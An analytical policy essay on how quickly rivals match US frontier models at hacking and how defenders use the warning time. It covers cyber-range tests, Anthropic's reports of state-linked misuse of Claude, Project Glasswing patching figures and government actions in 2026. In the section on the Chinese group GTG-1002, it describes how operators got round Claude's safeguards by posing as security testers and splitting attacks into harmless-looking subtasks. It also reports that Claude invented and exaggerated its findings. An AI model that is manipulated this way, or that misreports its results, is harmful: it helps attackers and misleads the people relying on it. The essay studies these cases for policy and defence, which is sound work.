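For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but V4 Pro got less far into the network, and extra attempts achieve little if they all get stuck at the same point. Its low price matters more for routine work. On single tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 had a smaller price advantage over Opus 4.6, at $6.12 to $15.17.

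Some attackers use models without paying. Anthropic describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties for a month in 2026 using stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the traffic appeared to come from them.

Money is therefore unlikely to stop a state from using a model to hack, and it would not stop many criminals either.

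### What simulated networks leave out

A successful attack on a cyber range is limited evidence that a model could attack a real, defended network. In July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no defensive tools, such as software that blocks suspicious programs. Setting off an alert carried no penalty, and the model started with some access to the network.

Alarms would considerably lower an attacker's odds of success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and each action has a 3 per cent chance of alerting the defenders. An attacker who gets every step right the first time has a 38 per cent chance (0.97^32) of going unnoticed. If each step takes two tries, that chance falls to 14 per cent.

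In other respects the ranges understate what a state could do, because AISI tested whether models could carry out an attack alone. A state could supply stolen passwords, private hacking tools and an expert to take over when the model gets stuck. GLM-5.2, for example, might have gone much further on The Last Ones if a human had helped it past the step where it stalled. A model can be useful to an intelligence service well before it can complete a range on its own.

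### Why armed forces adopt technology slowly

Political scientists have long studied why some armed forces adopt a new technology quickly and others never do. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) attributes much of the difference to money and organisation. He argues that a state needs the funds to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

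The aircraft carrier shows how hard the second requirement can be. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was committed to battleships and at first used the aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. According to Horowitz, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Every European country got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

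Neither requirement is much of an obstacle to hacking with AI, because the attempts are cheap and a hacking unit that already works with software tools can add another without reorganising. Horowitz expected that a military algorithm might be expensive to create but could spread more easily once it existed, because it would be software. Technologies with commercial uses also tend to spread faster than purely military ones.

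Organisation matters far more when armed forces want a model to help direct a battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions, which war may not provide.

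The Cipher Brief concludes that an American lead of a few months has almost no military significance, because armed forces take years to integrate AI. That is reasonable for command systems and weapons, but hacking units can benefit from a new model almost immediately.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018) argue that states are slow to copy modern weapons because the weapons are so complex. In their view, growing complexity has more than cancelled out two advantages that rising powers were once commonly assumed to have: copying the leader saved time and money, and global trade and the internet had made copying easier. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters.

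Espionage is of limited help, because a thief can steal designs but not the experience of the people who made them work. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote a remark by the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the Gillis add that China would still need a long and expensive process of trial and error.

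Model weights are an exception to much of this argument. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build it, but a copied model is already finished and includes abilities its makers could not fully explain.

The argument still applies to weapons that combine a model with sensors, engines and explosives. A copied model can write guidance software for a missile on the day a state obtains it, but engineers still have to build the missile and make it fly.

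### China's record in spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguishes a country's ability to invent technologies from its ability to spread them through the economy. In testimony to US senators, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he argued that China was much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. To compare the two, he divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

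| Country | Average ranking for innovation | Average ranking for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at innovation but about 20 places behind at diffusion. Ding also noted that in 2018 American companies were more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he blamed part of the problem on censorship, data rules and a shortage of people trained to use AI.

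These figures describe China before most of its current models existed, and adoption has since grown quickly. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, reports that 42.8 per cent of China's population had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 17.6 per cent a year earlier. A survey found American use of 54.6 per cent, but it covered only working-age adults. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through industry and public services than about building the most advanced model. Free open-weight models support that policy. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

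Assessments of China's position in AI can quickly become outdated. In his 2023 testimony, Ding repeated his and two co-authors' judgment that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Less than a year and a half later, DeepSeek was about four months behind.

Even if the diffusion deficit persists, it is weak evidence about a state's ability to hack, because an intelligence service needs only one competent unit to adopt a model, not thousands of small companies. Ding told the senators that his argument was mainly about economic growth and that measures of innovation might be the better guide to military power. He added that a military can introduce an advanced system quickly but spread it slowly through its branches.

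### Historical lags

Earlier military technologies took years to pass from one power to another.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | About 3 years |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Stealth fighter of the F-22's generation, in service | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | About 12 years |

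Soviet spies obtained details of the American plutonium bomb during the Second World War, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce the plutonium. The comparison with AI fails here, because a state with a copy of a model's weights has no equivalent task, apart from obtaining the chips to run it.

The dates also don't show differences in quality and number. A country that has just tested its first weapon does not yet have an arsenal, and the Gillis doubt that China's stealth fighter is as good as the American one. All three followers eventually succeeded, and including failures such as the Soviet carrier programme would make the typical lag longer.

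The table measures how long followers took to build something, and Chinese developers have already built equivalents of many American models within months. The Prussian railways are a closer parallel to the next stage, because Prussia's rivals had the same equipment but needed time to learn how to use it.

### A Chinese group that used Claude

A state can also use an American model instead of waiting for its own developers to build a comparable one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic caught the group using Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful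 break-ins.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The copies searched for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The group used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude.

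Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude also slowed the group down by often exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

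There are good reasons to treat the account with caution. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same intruders, which made some outside security researchers sceptical. The company also sells AI for defence against such attacks, and its report recommends that security teams use it. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, says more cautiously that the group has a "likely China nexus".

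The 80-to-90-per-cent figure measures how much labour the group saved, and doesn't show that Claude could have run the campaign without the group. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests. A person's choice of target may matter more than a model's scans of hundreds of services, even though the scans involve many more actions.

If the account is broadly right, there was no lag for this kind of attack, because the group used an American developer's model while it was still current. That would not fit the preview claim, which assumes that rivals get a capability after American developers do.

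Using Claude, however, allowed Anthropic to watch the operation, ban the accounts and warn the victims, which it did over ten days. The group would have avoided this by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far on AISI's simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. A Chinese group could therefore probably have run a similar operation on a Chinese model about nine months later, with no American company able to see it.

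### Cases from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic described many more operations and linked several of them to states or their armed forces. The table lists four of them.

| Place | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A spy group that fits public reporting on the hackers called Midnight Blizzard | Phishing, malware and data theft, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight organisations and the software kit for a drone's vision system |
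| China | A defence researcher with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences | Software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences | 12 versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Iran | An actor who also wrote software for Iranian state systems | Tracking American naval forces from public sources | Targeting handbooks and a list of known flaws in ships' equipment |
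| Yemen | Weapons engineers in the north of the country | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, which apparently failed |

The Russian group had gone furthest in automating its work. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, so this rewriting removes some of their advantage. The group also took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices. Microsoft published its own report on that technique in July 2026, which gives this case some support from outside Anthropic.

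Another case suggests that a small team no longer needs much experience to run an espionage operation. Anthropic traced one such operation, against about 50 organisations, to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Anthropic doesn't say who directed them. They scouted foreign governments but carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China, so they had the technical ability to attack more targets than they chose to.

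The Yemeni engineers' case shows that a model helps less with getting a weapon to work than with writing its software. They used several copies of Claude in place of a software team. One wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. Within hours of the failed launch, they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. As the Gillis would expect, they still had to build the weapon by trial and error, even with easy access to software.

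Only one case of misuse in the September report, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The rest involved older or less capable models, and no hacking operation depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly helped attackers do familiar work faster and against more victims. A test that measures only rare expert skills would miss much of this danger.

For this reason, CNAS argues that governments should ask what Chinese models can already do, not just how far they trail American ones. A model good enough for a spying campaign is a threat even if a better one exists. On that view, a longer American lead would do little to reduce the threat from ordinary espionage, because rivals' models are already good enough for it. The lead would still matter for harder attacks, such as those on well-defended networks.

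Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that of 832 accounts Anthropic studied, 67.3 per cent used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network after breaking in. The firm warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open-weight ones to avoid its monitoring.

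Some of the weapons developers could continue their work without Claude after Anthropic banned them. The Chinese researcher had already connected the jamming software to a model on an internal network, and the Yemeni engineers had built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

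## What governments and companies do with the warning time

The preview claim is useful only if someone acts on it. A developer or a government institute tests what an American model can do. Officials and companies then warn the people at risk, who fix their weaknesses before a rival catches up. Anthropic, its partners and several governments followed these steps in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and the figures they published show where the process is slow.

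### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the warning time an "adaptation buffer". It is the period between a dangerous capability first appearing in the best models and becoming widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

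The buffer ends at different times for different attackers. A state with a strong AI industry will usually have a capability before a terrorist group does, unless a developer publishes the weights and both get it at once. The buffer's start can vary too. Toner counts from when forecasters can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before anyone has built it. If a company can tell defenders in January what its April model will do, the defenders gain three months even though the rival's schedule hasn't changed.

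Toner suggests lengthening the warning time through better forecasts and a modest delay in the spread of new models, such as keeping them private for some months. Governments and companies could use that time to train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological weapons, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

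She doesn't promise that this will be enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also less hopeful that adaptation can address loss of control, because people have long experience with new weapons but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations took part at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to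 have similarly capable models within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

Finding flaws turned out to be quick. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

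Repairs took much longer, especially in open-source software, which companies everywhere use but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. An outside security firm usually reproduces each suspected flaw and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to write a patch, which users have to install. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

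The table compares figures from two dates on the public dashboard where Anthropic tracks this work. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
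| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The dashboard also listed at least 28,000 suspected flaws that Anthropic had neither sent for outside review nor reported directly.

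Anthropic says patches lag behind reports because it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. That delay explains the low figure in May but not the one in November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of that first group would still have been open more than five months later. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce, and it sent most of the early reports without outside review, so some were probably wrong. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also found later that many of its reports were duplicates.

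In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. But by then it had reported 530 such flaws, and maintainers had patched only 75. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones and is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans software and suggests repairs, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November.

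The difference determines who has time to spare before a rival catches up. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks, two days after the November count. A company that patched its software within weeks had months to spare, but an organisation that relied on the unpatched open-source projects did not. However, nobody has published a test of whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can find the same flaws.

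### The cost of hurried repairs

A patch protects only the people who install it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that, according to the security company VulnCheck, the median time attackers take to use a flaw after its publication fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A hospital that takes three months to install updates would therefore be too late for more than half of the flaws that attackers go on to use.

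Installing updates faster also risks causing outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and cites experts who warned that rushed patches can fail. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time security upgrades for recent failures in banking services (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

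Some commentators also blamed patches for other failures that month, which grounded flights across the United States and shut down a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), but the evidence for that is weaker. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that one such account relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. The transport secretary, for example, blamed a contractor replacing copper wiring. Still, the banking failures alone give operators of essential services a reason to test updates before installing them, so installing patches will probably remain slower than writing them.

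### Three government actions in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026). Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to repair first. He also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

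A separate part of the order covers new models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to lead such evaluations, but the order gives its parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

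Thirty days of early access is a quarter of a four-month lag, so it could lengthen the warning time considerably. Whether it does depends on what the agencies share, because a hospital can't act on a classified result. If a developer delays its release to partners to make room for the government's review, private defenders lose those thirty days.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

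The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case the model also showed how to exploit the flaw. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. OpenAI faced pressure too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

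The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued their joint warning on 22 June, while the ban was in force. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will transform hacking and defence sooner than industry expects, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It urges organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, control who can log in and rehearse their response to an attack.

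The agencies did not name China, estimate a lag or give evidence for their timeline. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that advanced hacking models would be publicly available within the year. Officials told Axios's *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. The agencies' statement is therefore consistent with the preview claim but adds little evidence for it. Its advice is sound whichever country's model an attacker uses.

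### Defenders who lose access

One objection to restricting American models is that defenders need them too. During the June ban, when British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand defenders could not use Anthropic's two newest models, the Five Eyes agencies told organisations to use AI in their defence. The harm was limited because the ban lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models available.

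The ban also seems to have kept little from China. Anthropic repeated the tests in the Amazon report and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the ban lifted. CyberScoop also reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese models could already do what the report described.

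An official defending the ban could reply that the government had to decide before it knew how serious the problem was. If users could have removed all of Fable 5's safeguards, any attacker with an account would have had Mythos-level skills immediately. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

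Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks legitimate users' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Limited access for defenders is a better compromise than a ban based on nationality. Glasswing gave people who could repair important software a head start over attackers. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that restricting Mythos Preview to security researchers sounded necessary to him (Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200. Wider access would help most where organisations can repair their own code. For volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle, another model that finds flaws would mainly add to the backlog.

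Restrictions can also drive customers to other suppliers. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system, which switches between publicly available models, as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Unpredictable restrictions make that pitch more attractive. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, criticised the review process for its unknown standards and contested legal basis. It added that checks on releases miss dangers from models that companies use internally.

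### Whether American research brings the danger forward

A deeper objection is that American companies help rivals gain the capabilities that the preview claim predicts they will have. Rivals can learn from the companies' models what is possible and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation, and thieves can steal the weights. Even repairs can help attackers. Lichtenberg cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88 per cent of attacks using a published demonstration of a flaw came within 48 hours of its publication. Anthropic therefore usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, but that doesn't protect users who still haven't installed the patch.

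Anthropic could reply that holding back would have changed little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and matched it on some hacking tests, and Moonshot found that hacking skill grew out of general training in programming. This argument is a reasonable defence of one company but not of the whole American industry. If every developer builds a dangerous model because it expects the others to, that expectation is partly what causes them all to build one.

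Suppose a rival working alone would acquire a hacking capability in month 24, but would acquire it in month 6 if an American company built it in month 0. Suppose also that defenders need nine months to make repairs and start when they first see the capability.

| | Rival has the capability | Repairs finished | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company builds it first | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
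| Rival builds it alone | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |

The American model brings the danger forward by 18 months but shortens the exposure by six. But suppose defenders don't need a demonstration and finish two-thirds of the work during the first 24 months. If the rival built the capability alone, defenders would then be exposed for only three months, and much later, so the American model would make them worse off.

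The answer therefore depends partly on whether defenders would act without an urgent warning, and their record isn't encouraging. CyberScoop observed that the Five Eyes advice had barely changed in decades, which suggests that many organisations had ignored it. Finding thousands of specific flaws led to repairs that general advice had not. This is a reason to test capable models and share the results with defenders, but it doesn't show that companies had to build the models as fast as they did.

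### Interested parties

Companies and officials can also gain from exaggerating the threat. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release advertises how good the model is, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, noted that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic would not release details. An early count by VulnCheck supported some of this scepticism, finding that only one of 75 public records of flaws that mentioned Anthropic explicitly credited Glasswing.

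Later evidence answers some of these complaints. By November, maintainers and cataloguers had issued 733 public identifiers for flaws that Claude models found. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the suspected flaws they reviewed, although Anthropic had engaged those firms. The company also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it still keeps secret, so that outsiders can later check that it didn't alter the details. Anthropic itself partly supports Schneier's point about other models, saying that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. AISI and CAISI found that Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage at exploiting flaws and attacking whole networks.

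Public counts of software flaws can make the danger look greater than it is. The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, gives a weekly peak of 5,461 in October. But Lichtenberg reports a recount that found little growth in the number of flaws needing urgent repair. The records also don't show which flaws AI found, so the increase can't be used to measure AI's effect.

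The claim about foreign rivals is easier to check because Anthropic forecast in early June that it would come true in six to 12 months. About five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, so one model doesn't fully confirm it, but Anthropic evidently didn't exaggerate the speed of its closest Chinese follower.

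Officials' incentives also differ. An agency that wants a larger budget may stress how close China is, while a president who wants credit for American success may stress how far behind it is. In June, Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot".

### Three policies from one claim

People who accept that rivals will soon match American models still disagree about what to do. Some want developers to slow down because they expect every advance to reach hostile states and criminals within months. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that some of AI's biggest supporters increasingly agree with its critics that companies should stop advancing until they understand where the technology is going. The article opposes a pause, arguing that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would not restrain AI.

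The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is complicated. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that the nuclear regime was at least partly enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Without a treaty, an American slowdown would do little to delay a rival that has its own methods and doesn't depend on American models.

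The Trump administration, by contrast, wants American companies to move faster. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the administration believes moving faster is essential to outcompete China. CSIS says that nobody has substantiated this view and that some large technology companies don't share it.

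If US AI development sped up while China's pace stayed the same, defenders would have more warning time for each new capability, but they would also face new capabilities more often. Having eight months of warning instead of four would help a software company that patches in weeks, but would do little for an open-source project with a years-long backlog of repairs.

A third group wants to invest in defence whatever the lag turns out to be. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for this as a complement to controls on the models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy, and proposes AI that detects and responds to attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that how well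 defenders can harden their systems increasingly matters more than whether adversaries can get computing power.

CSIS supports the 30-day review of new models, but most of its proposals are about defence. It wants Congress to fund the defence of open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. It concedes that AI-based defence has had its strongest results in controlled tests and pilot projects, and that attackers may move faster than defenders during the transition.

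These policies can be combined. Toner accepts short delays in releasing dangerous models to give defenders time, and says that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want little more than that. Investment in defence doesn't require an accurate estimate of the lag. The Glasswing figures suggest that the money should go first to people who can check reports, write patches and test them before installation, since models already find flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them.
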